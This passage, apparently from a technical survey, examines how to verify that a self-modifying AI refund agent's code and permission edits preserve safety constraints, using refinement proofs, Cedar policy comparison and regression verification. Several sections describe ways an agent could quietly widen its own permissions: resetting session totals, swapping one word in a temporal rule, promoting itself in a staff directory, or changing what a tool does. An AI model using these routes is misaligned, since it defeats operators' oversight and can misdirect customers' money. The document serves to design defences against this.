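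### Refinement that keeps secrets

One remedy is to require that the old version look deterministic to the customer. Guttman credits this approach to Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, and explains that no refinement of such a system can reveal anything about the secret activity. But a refund agent would rarely qualify, because its wording varies by chance. Guttman also considers a complete ban on information flow too strong for most systems, which have to release some information. For example, the shop may want to tell a gift's recipient that it has refunded the gift without revealing the price.

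Morgan instead changes the refinement relation. Alongside the hidden value h, the proof tracks its "shadow" H, the set of values that h could still have, given the program's code and everything the observer has seen. The new version must leave the observer at least as uncertain as the old one did:

H(old) ⊆ H(new).

H is {0, 1} after the old agent's reply but either {0} or {1} after the new agent's reply, so the patch fails. Overwriting the digit later would not help, because Morgan assumes the observer remembers every earlier value.

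The rule also catches less obvious leaks. Morgan's main example is a protocol that lets three diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill, without learning who. Each pair of diners tosses a coin that the third cannot see. Each diner then announces 1 if an odd number of these statements are true: the first coin they see shows 1, the second shows 1, and they paid. Every coin counts in two announcements and cancels out, so the three announcements together reveal only whether one of the diners paid.

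Suppose a programmer replaces this rule with ordinary arithmetic, so that each diner announces one coin plus their payment bit minus the other coin. The coins still cancel and the final answer is the same, so the change is a valid ordinary refinement. But a diner can announce 2 only if they paid, so the change is not a refinement under Morgan's relation.

Morgan's relation compares two programs without requiring either to be completely secure, so it suits an agent that has to reveal some information. But it covers only programs that run one step at a time with one observer, and it excludes loops and probability. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) formalises the shadow in the proof assistant Isabelle and uses it to derive conditions under which a refinement is secure.

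An agent that runs several tasks in parallel can leak information partway through a step. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an operating system where programs send each other messages. The send routine raises a counter, checks whether the security policy permits the message, and lowers the counter again if it doesn't. The final state reveals nothing, but another program that reads the counter before it is lowered can detect that someone tried to send a message. A proof that compares only the states before and after the call would miss this leak.

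Sun and colleagues therefore require each step of the new program either to be invisible to every observer or to correspond to a step of the specification that the security policy treats in the same way. The policy can let information pass through a trusted intermediary while forbidding the direct route. They applied the method to ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs separate, and found that two leaks known from its single-core version also exist in the multicore version. In their case studies, preserving security added little work to an ordinary refinement proof. The method does not cover timing leaks, so a customer might still learn something from how long a reply takes.

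An operator can also replace the privacy constraint with a stricter rule about single runs. The disclosure rules in the contracts of David and colleagues are of this kind, and ordinary refinement preserves them.

### Error rates

Because trace sets leave out frequencies, a valid refinement can still leak a secret or make more errors. Suppose the reference digit equals the secret h in 99% of replies and the other digit in 1%. All four combinations of secret and digit are still possible, so the traces are the same as the old agent's and generalized noninterference holds, but a customer who sees the digit can be nearly certain of the secret. Similarly, a version that sends 1 refund in 10 to the wrong person can have the same trace set as one that missends 1 in 20,000.

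Removing traces can also make an average worse. Clarkson and Schneider consider a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. A system with possible response times of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 seconds has a mean of 0.8 seconds. A refinement that removes the two fastest raises the mean to 1.3 seconds, which breaks the limit.

The shop could avoid the problem with a rule that applies to each run, such as at most one misdirected refund in every block of 10,000. Trace inclusion preserves this rule, but a version with a low average error rate would still often break it by chance. If errors were independent and occurred at an average rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the version would violate the rule in about 9% of blocks.

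A proof that preserves the rate itself needs a model with probabilities. The simplest is a Markov chain, in which the system moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Developers rarely know these exactly, so an interval Markov chain gives a range for each. In an example from *Parametric Verification* (2019), the system moves from one state to another with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The probabilities of all moves out of a state must add up to 1, so fixing one limits the others. One interval Markov chain refines another if every Markov chain that fits the first one's ranges also fits the second one's.

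Suppose the refund agent identifies the wrong customer in at most 1 request in 1,000, and a later check misses at most 5% of these mistakes. Then at most 0.5 refunds in 10,000 go to the wrong person. If a patch lets the check miss up to 15%, the bound rises to 1.5 in 10,000, which is above the shop's limit. If the patch lets it miss up to 8% instead, the bound is 0.8 in 10,000, which meets the limit. Neither patch refines the old version's ranges.

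Such comparisons can be expensive. *Consistency and Refinement for Interval Markov Chains* shows that deciding refinement between two of these specifications takes exponential time in the worst case. Several extensions let developers write richer specifications:

- *Constraint Markov Chains* allows formulas that link several probabilities. The shop could require that wrong recipients and wrong amounts together make up at most 1 refund in 10,000.
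- Delahaye, Katoen and colleagues, in *Abstract Probabilistic Automata*, combine limits on probabilities with steps that a system "may" or "must" be able to take. A specification could then limit errors and also require the agent to accept stop requests.
- Delahaye, Fahrenberg and colleagues, in *Refinement and Difference for Probabilistic Automata*, give an algorithm for failed refinements. It approximates the set of systems that satisfy one specification but not the other, which could show a developer what went wrong.

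None of these methods supplies the probabilities. For a language model, the figure of 1 in 1,000 has to come from tests and is only as reliable as those tests. The proof can then show how errors in different parts of the agent combine, and which of the limits a patch to ordinary code would break.

Whether refinement preserves the fairness constraint depends on how the shop defines fairness. Trace inclusion preserves a rule that any two requests differing only in the customer's name must receive the same decision, because that rule applies to every pair of runs. It does not preserve a rule that the agent must approve refunds equally often for different groups of customers, because that rule is about rates.

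### New kinds of action

When an agent gives itself a new tool, its traces can contain events that did not exist when someone wrote the constraint. Suppose the refund agent adds a tool that issues gift cards. The approval rule mentions refunds but not gift cards, so it is unclear whether the agent may issue an $800 card without approval.

Murray's notation shows how much depends on the way the rule is written. Let B be the set of all the old events that the rule permits, so B = Σ − A. Before the change, "anything except A" and "only events in B" describe the same behaviour:

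CHAOS(Σ − A) = CHAOS(B).

The new tool adds the event g, issuing a gift card, so the set of all events becomes Σ′ = Σ ∪ {g}. This event is in neither the forbidden set A nor the allowed set B, so CHAOS(Σ′ − A) permits it and CHAOS(B) rejects it. A checker would accept the new tool under the first wording of the rule and reject it under the second, although the two were equivalent before the change.

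Forbidding anything not already allowed is safer, but it blocks every new kind of action until the operator extends the contract. The protection also depends on how the system describes events. The contract that David and colleagues write for security agents has only three classes of effect: network access, file access and running a program. If the gift card tool works by sending a web request to the shop's own server, the monitor may register only a kind of network access that the contract already allows. To treat gift cards separately, the operator would have to define a new class of effect with its own details and rules.

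More detailed descriptions can cause the opposite problem. David and colleagues note that one web request also involves looking up the site's address and setting up an encrypted connection. If the contract counts these as separate events, the operator must explicitly allow each one, or the monitor will block the request.

The operator can also translate the new events into old ones. Clarkson and Schneider use an interpretation function α, which turns each trace of the new system into a trace in the terms of the specification. The requirement becomes

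α(T(new)) ⊆ P.

The shop could translate an $800 gift card into an $800 refund, so that the card needs approval. It could also leave out events that the rule doesn't concern, such as looking up a parcel on a courier's website. The protection depends entirely on this translation, α. If α left out gift cards, the proof would succeed no matter how many the agent issued, so the operator has to write α or at least approve it.

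### Changed surroundings

A proof about an agent also makes assumptions about its surroundings, including the bank, the customers and any other agents. Write A ∥ E for agent A running in surroundings E. The proof establishes that

T(A ∥ E) ⊆ P for every E that satisfies the assumptions.

If the surroundings stop satisfying the assumptions, the proof no longer applies, even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, the bank might begin to repeat any payment order it doesn't confirm within a minute. A single call to the payment tool could then pay a customer twice, and a gate that runs only when the agent modifies itself would not detect the change.

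David and colleagues deal with a case like this in their contracts for security agents. The operator authorises tests on a company's domain names, and a compiler turns these names into IP addresses for the monitor to check. The owner of a name can later point it to a different address, so they fix the addresses only for a stated period and treat a change as a reason to show again that the contract fits the real system. The shop could likewise give its proofs an expiry date, and repeat them sooner if the bank announces a change to its payment system.

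Another agent can also invalidate a proof. Suppose the shop adds a second refund agent, and each agent keeps its own unapproved refunds to $500 per order. Together they could refund $800 on one order without approval while each stayed within its own limit. Sun and colleagues use rely-guarantee reasoning, a method for programs that run in parallel. Each program's proof includes what the program relies on the others to do and what it guarantees to them. The first agent's proof would rely on nobody else paying refunds on its orders. The second agent cannot guarantee this, so the conflict would appear before the shop deployed the second agent.

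Assumptions about customers are harder to check. Suppose the agent misdirects refunds only when two customers share a name, which happens in 1% of orders, and its overall error rate is 1 in 10,000. If the shop expands and shared names rise to 5% of orders, the error rate rises to 5 in 10,000 even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop would have to keep measuring how often customers share a name and repeat the analysis when that rate moves outside the assumed range.

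### Constraints and the relations that preserve them

In this table, plain refinement means that every finite trace of the new version is also a trace of the old one.

| Type of constraint | Example | Does plain refinement preserve it? | Relation that would preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No refund over $500 without approval | Yes | Plain refinement |
| Liveness and availability | The agent accepts and obeys every stop request | No | Failures-divergences refinement, or refusal traces for some rules; some fairness conditions need other proofs |
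| Privacy that relies on an observer's uncertainty | The reference digit reveals nothing about h | No | Morgan's relation, or step-by-step matching for parallel programs |
| Agreement between every pair of runs | Requests that differ only in the customer's name get the same decision | Yes | Plain refinement |
| Rates | Fewer than 1 refund in 10,000 goes to the wrong person | No | Probabilistic refinement, with probabilities from tests |
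| Rules that new kinds of action may affect | Gift cards need the same approval as refunds | Only if the rule covers the new events | Trace inclusion after an approved translation of the new events |
| Any constraint whose proof depends on the surroundings | Two agents together pay at most $500 per order without approval | Only while the assumptions hold | Rely-guarantee refinement, with a new proof when the assumptions change |

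## Configuration changes: checking that permissions have not widened

Companies already pay for automatic refinement checks on one part of an agent, its permissions file. This file defines the set of requests the agent may make. A new file refines the old one if it allows nothing that the old one denied. If it does, and a monitor applies it to every tool call, the monitor will block every request that the old file would have blocked.

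### The comparison query

To compare two versions of a file, a checker looks for a request r that satisfies

allow_new(r) ∧ ¬allow_old(r).

It passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or shows that none exist. If no request satisfies the formula, the new file refines the old one. If the solver finds one, that request is a counterexample the operator can read. The solver works on the conditions in the rules instead of trying requests one at a time, so its answer covers every possible amount and date.

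Suppose the refund agent's file contains three rules:

- Permit refunds under $500.
- Permit refunds of $500 or more if a human approval is on record.
- Forbid refunds on orders more than 90 days old.

A forbid rule overrides any permission, as it does in a similar example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Let a be the amount in dollars, p the statement that an approval is on record, and d the age of the order in days. The old file allows a refund when

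(a < 500 ∨ (a ≥ 500 ∧ p)) ∧ d ≤ 90.

The agent proposes to merge the two permissions into one shorter rule:

(a < 500 ∨ p) ∧ d ≤ 90.

A counterexample would have to be a refund that meets the 90-day limit but matches neither of the old permissions. It would therefore be for at least $500 and have no approval. The merged rule also denies such a refund, so no counterexample exists and the merger is safe.

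Now suppose the agent also deletes the forbid rule and writes a stricter limit of 60 days into the merged rule, for refunds without approval:

(a < 500 ∧ d ≤ 60) ∨ p.

The edit widens permissions, even though it shortens the file and cuts the time limit from 90 days to 60. The solver can return an approved refund of $800 on a 200-day-old order, which the new file allows. The old file denied it because the forbid rule applied to every refund, including approved ones. The refund breaks none of the shop's five constraints, so the edit would have passed a check against those alone.

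AWS gives another example of an addition to a file that widens permissions. A rule permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. An edit narrows the exception to orders that contain such products and exceed 200 units, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

### From Margrave to CheckNoNewAccess

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, an early tool for such comparisons. In the paper's example, a company finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the access policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. Few organizations have a precise list of properties to check, so Margrave compares the two versions of the policy directly.

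Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a graph that tests one yes-or-no fact at a time, such as whether the user is a student, and ends in a decision. To compare two policies, it follows both graphs together and labels each outcome with a pair of decisions, such as "deny before, permit now". In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and mistakenly gives them all the rights of faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new policy allows and the old one did not. Four of them involve final grades, which the change should not have affected.

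The comparison took 2 milliseconds on the policy of a real conference management system, which involved 50 yes-or-no facts. But in the worst case, a diagram grows exponentially with the number of facts. Margrave also did not support complex conditions or most types of data, so it could not have handled the refund agent's dollar limits.

Amazon sells a similar check for IAM, the system that controls access to its cloud services. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes CheckNoNewAccess, which compares an updated policy with the existing one and returns FAIL if the update grants more access. In its example, the existing policy lets users start and stop only the servers tagged with their own name, and the update fails because it omits that condition. Customers can run the check from a web page, a command line or their own programs. Amazon charges for each check,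 according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*.

Developers can also run the check whenever someone proposes a change to a shared code repository, comparing the proposal with a fixed reference policy. This policy typically allows a broad range of actions but denies the dangerous ones. For the refund agent, it could deny unapproved refunds over $500 and the deletion of order records. The agent could then tighten its permissions and later loosen them again, as long as they stay within the reference policy.

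*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that Zelkova, Amazon's tool for analysing IAM policies, runs a billion times a day. Its method is sound, meaning that if it finds a policy has some property, the policy does have it, but it is not complete, so it can raise false alarms. If an agent often edits its own permissions, each false alarm would cause a harmless change to be rejected or a person to be asked an unnecessary question.

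### Why Cedar can answer the question

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether one allows only what the other allows. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a permissions language restricted enough that an algorithm can always decide this for its rules. Cedar rules have no loops and cannot change data. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, and the order of the rules does not matter. A whole file therefore translates into a single formula, as the refund agent's did above.

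Groups made this harder. Cedar rules can refer to groups inside other groups, such as a support team within a department. The solver has no information about groups unless the formula describes them, so it might return a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. This can't happen in a real organization, so the alarm would be false. Adding a condition that no group contains itself would rule out such cases, but applying it to all groups makes the problem undecidable, and the solver may then run out of time or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues noticed that any given set of rules can look up only a limited number of users, groups and resources. They impose the condition on those alone, which removes the false alarms and keeps the problem decidable. Translating and solving a query took 75 milliseconds on average in their tests.

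AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a free tool based on this work, which Amazon released in June 2025. The tool compares two files for each kind of action and gives one of four results: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The refund agent's 60-day edit is incomparable because it also denies an unapproved $100 refund on a 75-day-old order, which the old file allowed. Only "equivalent" and "less permissive" count as refinement.

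### What SymCert proves and what it trusts

An error in translating the rules into formulas could make the solver check the wrong property. Torlak's framework, SymCert, therefore includes Lean proofs that the translation preserves the rules' meaning and that every reported counterexample is a possible Cedar request. Five analyses built on SymCert are sound and complete, including one that checks whether one policy allows everything that another allows. With the framework in place, writing them and proving them correct took one working day.

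The proofs assume that the SMT solver is correct. If the solver wrongly reports a counterexample, the operator can catch the error by running both files on that request. If it wrongly reports that none exists, the operator has no request to test, and an edit that widens access could pass.

Amazon's production service also runs a rewrite of the program Torlak verified, in the programming language Rust, rather than the verified program itself. Engineers compare the two every day on random inputs. Cutler and colleagues found nearly two dozen bugs by testing other parts of Cedar this way, so the comparison is useful, but it does not prove the Rust program correct.

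The analyses also assume that every record a rule refers to exists. In Cedar, a forbid rule blocks a request only if its condition evaluates to true. If the shop's database failed to supply an order, the 90-day rule would produce an error, and Cedar could allow a refund that the rule should have blocked.

Torlak ran the analyses on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the largest example needed 7 seconds for 448 queries. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight, where one rule made another unnecessary. These applications have at most 15 rules each, so the results don't show how the method performs on a large company's permissions.

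### A gate for an agent's own permissions

AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, already uses Cedar rules to control an agent's tool calls. The calls go through a gateway, which applies the rules outside the agent's code and denies any call that no rule permits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's full release in March 2026.

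A shop could combine this gateway with the comparison query to check the agent's edits to its own permissions:

1. The agent submits a new permissions file but has no right to install it.
2. A separate program compares the file with the shop's reference policy.
3. If the file allows nothing beyond the reference policy, the program installs it.
4. Otherwise, a person receives the counterexample and decides.

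The person would not have to review the whole file. For the 60-day edit, if the reference policy kept the 90-day rule, they would only have to decide whether the agent may refund $800 on a 200-day-old order with approval.

A fixed reference policy also protects safeguards that currently have no effect. Suppose the file contains an extra rule that forbids unapproved refunds over $500. Since no other rule permits such refunds, deleting the rule doesn't change what is permitted, and a comparison with the previous version returns "equivalent". Later, the shop adds a rule that permits goodwill refunds to loyal customers. The comparison now shows wider access, which the staff expect, so they may approve the change without noticing that the $500 limit is gone. A comparison with a reference policy that denies unapproved refunds over $500 would reveal the missing limit.

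The gate would accept a file that denies too much, even one that denies every request. Cedar Analysis can report when a file blocks all requests of a certain kind, so the shop could reject edits that prevent the agent from paying refunds or from cancelling queued payments after a stop request.

No product appears to apply this comparison automatically to an agent's edits to its own permissions. AgentCore checks rules for logical errors, such as conflicts and redundancy, when someone attaches them to a gateway, but AWS offers the comparison of versions as a separate command-line tool. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, may come closest to an automatic check. Raman's *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026) gives decidable policy comparison as a reason for adopting Cedar and lists a "prover" among planned features. Clash's *Policy Language* describes a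 permissions file that agents can edit. Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon launched Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules. This checks the agent's actions rather than changes to the rules.

### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it cannot stop the refund agent from splitting an $800 refund into two payments of $400. AgentCore therefore also supports Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that require an earlier approval or keep a running total below a limit. The shop could use a running-total rule to limit the total amount refunded without approval.

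However, Cedar's analysis tools don't work on these conditions, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). In one of its examples, a rule limits transfers to $5,000 in total, and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. The rule denies the third transfer if it adds up requests, but allows all three if it adds up responses, because none has finished when the rule is checked. The two versions differ by one word, so an agent could widen its permissions by changing that word, and the comparison query could not detect it.

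The shop could make the rules about earlier calls read-only and let the agent edit only the rest. Dogwood checks whether each condition about earlier calls holds and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field. A checker could treat this field as an unknown true-or-false value and compare everything else, though existing tools may not support this.

The running total also covers only a single session and looks back at most 24 hours. The caller chooses the session's identifier, so an agent that controls it could pay $400 in one session and $400 in the next. Adding or updating a temporal rule ends the current sessions, and new ones start with an empty history, so even a harmless edit could reset the total.

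### Changes the comparison misses

The comparison covers whether the rules allow a request, not what a tool does with it. Suppose the agent patches its payment tool so that the amount in a request applies to each item instead of the whole order. A request for $400 on an order of three items now pays out $1,200. The permissions file hasn't changed, so the comparison still returns "equivalent". To guard against this, the operator has to check the tool's code or prevent the agent from changing it.

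Access can also widen when the data that rules refer to changes. Cutler and colleagues describe a to-do app whose rules let a list's readers view it. When the owner adds a team of interns to the readers, every intern gains access without any change to the rules. Similarly, if the shop's rules let managers approve refunds, an agent that can edit the staff directory could make itself a manager. Permission to edit the directory therefore has to count as permission to approve refunds.

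Permissions in separate files can also combine. The reference policy in AWS's example restricts who may pass a privileged role to a cloud service, because a developer who can create roles could otherwise gain more power by passing one. Suppose the refund agent has one file for payments and another for starting helper programs, and an edit to the second file lets it start a helper with a manager's rights. The comparison shows wider access in that file but no change in the payments file, so a reviewer may not realise that the edit affects refunds. The operator needs to compare everything the agent and its helpers can do together.

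Some settings have no set of allowed requests to compare. For a numeric setting, such as a spending cap or a limit on retries, a program can still check that the new number is no higher than the old one. It can't compare the names of language models this way, yet a weaker model may break the rules in its prompt more often, as happened in the SOPBench tests. The operator can keep a list of models that have passed the shop's tests and reject any other name.

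## Code patches: proving that a changed program still meets its contract

A patch to an agent's code can break a constraint even if the agent's permissions file stays the same. Checking a patch is harder than comparing permissions because code has loops, stored data and calls to other systems. Patches written by people are also often wrong. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes for major operating systems were incorrect. A checker can still prove many individual patches correct, but the operator first has to decide what it should prove.

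### Three obligations for a patch

Suppose the refund routine looks like this:

```
refund(order, amount):
    approved = false
    if amount > 200:
        approved = ask_person(order, amount)
        if not approved: return "refused"
    assert amount <= 500 or approved
    pay(order, amount)
    return "paid"
```

An assertion is a condition that must be true whenever the program reaches that line. The one here expresses the approval constraint.

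If the agent only tidies this code, the shop can require equivalence, meaning that both versions do the same thing on every input. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, propose proving this by joining the two versions into one program that ends with an assertion that their results agree. They took the idea from regression testing, in which developers run both versions on a set of test inputs and compare the outputs. For the refund routine, each version could keep a log of its questions to staff and its payments:

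```
log_old = refund_old(order, amount)
log_new = refund_new(order, amount)
assert log_old == log_new
```

Both versions receive the same order, amount and answer from the person. Suppose the tidied version moves the test "amount > 200" into a helper function. For refunds up to $200, both logs contain only a payment. For larger refunds, both contain a question, followed by a payment if the person agrees. So the assertion holds for every input.

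The patch that raises the threshold to $400 fails this test. For a $350 refund, the old log starts with a question and the new one contains only a payment. Someone then has to decide whether the difference is a mistake. Strichman and Godlin note that one change can produce an exponential number of such examples, so nobody could approve them one by one.

For patches that are meant to change behaviour, Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, ask a weaker question: can the new version break an assertion on an input where the old version broke none? Each version gets a flag that starts as true and becomes false if any assertion fails. The joined program then ends with

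```
assert safe_old implies safe_new
```

The $400 patch passes because every refund above $400 has a person's approval and every other refund is below $500. A $600 threshold would fail. The checker could return a $550 refund as a counterexample, since the old version pays it only with approval and the new one pays it immediately.

This check can also reveal what an old safeguard was doing. Suppose the routine also asserts, just before the payment, that the refund is no larger than the price of the order. The $400 patch now fails, and the checker can return as a counterexample a request for a $350 refund on a $300 order that a person would have refused. The old version stops at the refusal and never reaches the assertion, but the new version would pay too much. Staff approved nearly every request in this range, but their few refusals may have been the shop's only protection against overpayment.

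Neither comparison detects a defect that both versions share, such as skipping the approval step whenever the order database is down. To find it, the shop has to prove the original contract afresh for the new code:

```
requires amount > 0
ensures  no payment over 500 without approval
```

This proof does not use the old version. For the $400 patch, it covers two cases, amounts up to $400 and amounts above it, and succeeds in both. It fails if the code skips the question during an outage.

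A patch that repairs the defect will not be equivalent to the old version. For such repairs, Charalambous and colleagues use conditional equivalence, which requires the new version to agree with the old one only on inputs where the old one behaved correctly. This check allows the new version to do anything on the other inputs, so the shop would also want a new proof that it meets the contract.

### Why two versions can be easier to check than one

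Godlin and Strichman, in a later paper also called *Regression verification*, argue that proving two similar programs equivalent is often easier in practice than proving one of them correct. Nobody has to write down what the program should do, because the old version serves as the specification. The proof also splits naturally into parts. Suppose the function that computes an order's price contains thousands of lines of tax and shipping rules. If the patch leaves that function alone, the checker can treat it as unknown and assume only that equal inputs give equal results:

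same order and same stored data ⇒ same price.

The effort can then depend mainly on the size of the change, not on the size of the program.

Loops are easier for a similar reason. To verify a loop, a checker needs an invariant, which is a fact that stays true on every pass. An invariant can be hard to find for a single program, but for two nearly identical loops, a good first guess is that matching variables are equal.

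Lahiri and colleagues illustrate this with a function that copies text from one area of memory to another. A buggy version reads the next character before checking whether there is room for it, and the fixed version checks first. To prove the fixed version safe on its own, someone would have to specify the size of each area, how the sizes relate to the function's inputs, and where the copying position can be on each pass. None of this is needed to prove that the fixed version accesses only memory that the buggy version also accesses. Their tool found the facts about the loops needed for this proof automatically.

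Comparison also produces fewer false alarms. Lahiri and colleagues checked 127 versions of small C programs for a common memory error. Checking each version alone gave warnings for 110 of them, while comparing it with the previous version gave warnings for 50. With shortcuts that could miss some errors, the number fell to 22. The researchers confirmed two of the warnings as real bugs.

Charalambous and colleagues reduce the work further by comparing only what other code reads. In their example, a patch corrects a function that shrinks a box without reducing its height. The function's only caller reads only the width, so their tool needs a contract for the old version that specifies the width but not the height. It proves that the old version satisfies this contract, and then that the new version gives the same width as any result the contract allows. The patch passes, whereas a check for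 full equivalence would have rejected it.

### Loops, concurrency and outside services

Two versions of a program are harder to compare when they no longer run in step. Lahiri and colleagues tested a bug fix from the mail program Sendmail in which the new loop resets a counter at a limit while the old loop keeps counting. The counters are no longer equal, so the proof needs the weaker fact that the new counter never exceeds the old. Their tool could find that fact, but other changes take more ingenuity to verify. If a patch makes the refund routine pay for ten items at a time instead of one, the proof has to relate one pass of the new loop to ten passes of the old.

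Recursive functions, which call themselves, cause similar trouble. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made small changes to programs, such as turning a + b into b + a, and used automatic proof search in the language Lean to try to prove each new version equivalent to the old. For swaps like this one, the search succeeded in only 50 of 122 cases. Nearly all the failures involved recursive programs, which often need a proof by induction that the search could not construct.

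Many comparisons also cover only runs that finish, a limit that Charalambous and colleagues state for their own method. If a patch made the refund routine retry forever whenever the bank did not answer, their method could still accept it. The shop would need a separate proof that the routine always finishes, or a time limit enforced from outside the routine.

Programs that run several tasks at once can give different results for the same input, depending on timing. For example, two copies of the refund routine might both check an order for past refunds, find none, and both pay. Comparing one run of the old version with one run of the new is therefore not enough. In *Regression Verification for Multi-threaded Programs*, Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman note that earlier work covered only programs without parallel tasks or random choices, and develop two proof rules that break the comparison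 into smaller ones.

When a program calls outside services, a proof about it must assume something about the replies. Charalambous and colleagues treat each reply as part of the input that both versions share, which is reasonable if both versions make the same call at the same moment. But suppose a patch moves the look-up of earlier refunds from after the person's approval to before it. The versions appear equivalent in the proof because both look-ups return the same figure. In practice, the person may take an hour to approve, and if another refund goes out in the meantime, the new version will rely on an outdated figure. A proof could expose this only if its model let the figure change while the agent waits.

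### Reusing a safety proof

If the new version refines the old one, the shop can keep its old safety proof. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, make this a rule inside a logic for software that controls physical machines. They write [β]φ for "φ is true after every run of program β", and α ≤ β for "every result that α can reach, β can reach too". With β as the old version and α as the new one, the rule is

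α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ).

The shop could use this rule to approve a whole range of patches in advance. It would first prove the approval constraint for a deliberately loose version of the routine:

```
limit = any number from 0 to 500
if amount > limit: ask a person, and stop if they refuse
pay(order, amount)
```

A routine with a fixed limit of $200 refines this program, and so does one with a limit of $400. The agent could change the limit as often as it liked, and the checker would only have to confirm that the new limit is between $0 and $500.

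Some changes are safe only because of the surrounding code. If an earlier line rejects every refund over $10,000, the agent can delete a later branch that handles such refunds. Prebet and Platzer call this a local refinement. A new proof has to show that the earlier line always takes effect first, but the rest of the old proof stays valid.

They also show why a change that looks harmless needs a proof. Suppose a patch adds a new variable x, which starts at 0, and two instructions: stop unless x is 0, then set x to 1. No other code uses x, so the patch has no effect if the instructions run once, but in a loop they stop the program on the second pass. A routine that refunds an order item by item would refund only the first item.

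Even the unchanged parts of a program can take effort to verify. *Reasoning about Deltas* (Syeda, 2022) describes Amazon's work on proving that new versions of its authorization engine, which decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services, remain compatible with old ones. Identical data types in the old and new versions count as different types, so engineers need functions that convert between them before they can state that the two versions agree. Amazon built a tool, typeCart, that writes these functions for the verification language Dafny.

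### Proofs that AI writes and repairs

Most code comes without contracts or proofs, and an agent that often patched itself would constantly need new ones. Language models can write them, and nobody has to trust the models because a checker rejects invalid proofs.

Charalambous and colleagues have a model propose each contract, and they discard it if the verifier cannot prove that the old code satisfies it. Their tool found usable contracts for 36 to 40 of 51 small C programs, averaging about 20 lines, depending on which of three models they used. They also ran their equivalence checker on a benchmark of 272 program pairs. It never reported that two programs were equivalent when they were not, and it found nine pairs that were wrongly labelled as equivalent in the benchmark.

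Contracts can be especially necessary for AI-written code. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, observe that such code often leaves safety conditions to a function's callers instead of checking them inside the function. In one example, a function reads four bytes without checking that four are available. Every existing caller checks first, so the program works, but a later patch could add a caller that doesn't. Their tool has a model propose the missing condition and uses a solver to look for violations. The solver explores only a limited number of steps, so if it checked a refund loop for up to ten items, it could miss an error at the eleventh.

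A proof can also fail after a change that doesn't affect the program's behaviour. Mandiga and Li reran working proofs, unchanged, on 458 rewritten programs that Lean had proved equivalent to the originals. When the rewrite moved code into a separate function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of those by three specialised models. The people had written their proofs to check a benchmark, not to withstand changes, and most of the programs were very short. Among the broken proofs suitable for repair by renaming, changing a single name fixed 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 model proofs. A gate that rejected a patch whenever the old proof failed would therefore block many harmless changes, so it should first let the agent attempt a repair.

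Repair is riskier when the patch makes one of the proof's assumptions false. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, Wang (2026) used OpenAI's coding agent Codex on a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. The old proof assumed that older objects never point to newer ones, but a new version of the collector had to allow such pointers. Codex proposed a weaker assumption, that the collector records every such pointer, and Wang accepted it after review.

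The proof checker accepted the main theorem before the work was finished. A later audit found that the old assumption was still in the part connecting the theorem to the code. If it had stayed there, the proof would have excluded the behaviour that the new version was meant to support. The refund agent could make the same mistake when it starts paying in instalments. If the repaired proof still assumed one payment per order, the checker would accept it, but the proof would not cover instalments. Someone therefore has to review the theorem and its assumptions after every repair, which is manageable because they are much shorter than the proof.

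*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model revise a formal model of a system together with its proofs. The agent starts with a simple model and adds detail in steps, proving that each step refines the last. Across 27 systems with an average of 182 statements to prove, it proved 97.86% and took about 74 minutes per system. This leaves about four unproved statements per system on average, and a gate that demands a complete proof would reject a patch with even one.

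### A contract on every call to a language model

The refund routine above contains no language model. In the actual agent, a model reads the customer's message and decides how much to refund, and no checker can feasibly analyse its billions of weights. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, avoid this by proving facts about the code around each model call. Their system builds agents that write and improve their own programs, and it wraps every call in a guard. For the refund agent, a guard could look like this, where the balance is the price of the order minus any refunds already paid:

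```
choose_refund(order, request):
    error = ""
    repeat 5 times:
        amount = model(prompt(order, request, error))
        if 0 <= amount <= balance(order): return amount
        error = "amount must lie between 0 and the balance"
    return 0
```

The contract requires the result to be between zero and the balance. If the model's answer violates the contract, the guard rejects it and prompts the model again with a description of the error. After five failures, the guard uses the fallback, which is ordinary code that satisfies the contract without a model. In this example, the fallback returns a refund of zero.

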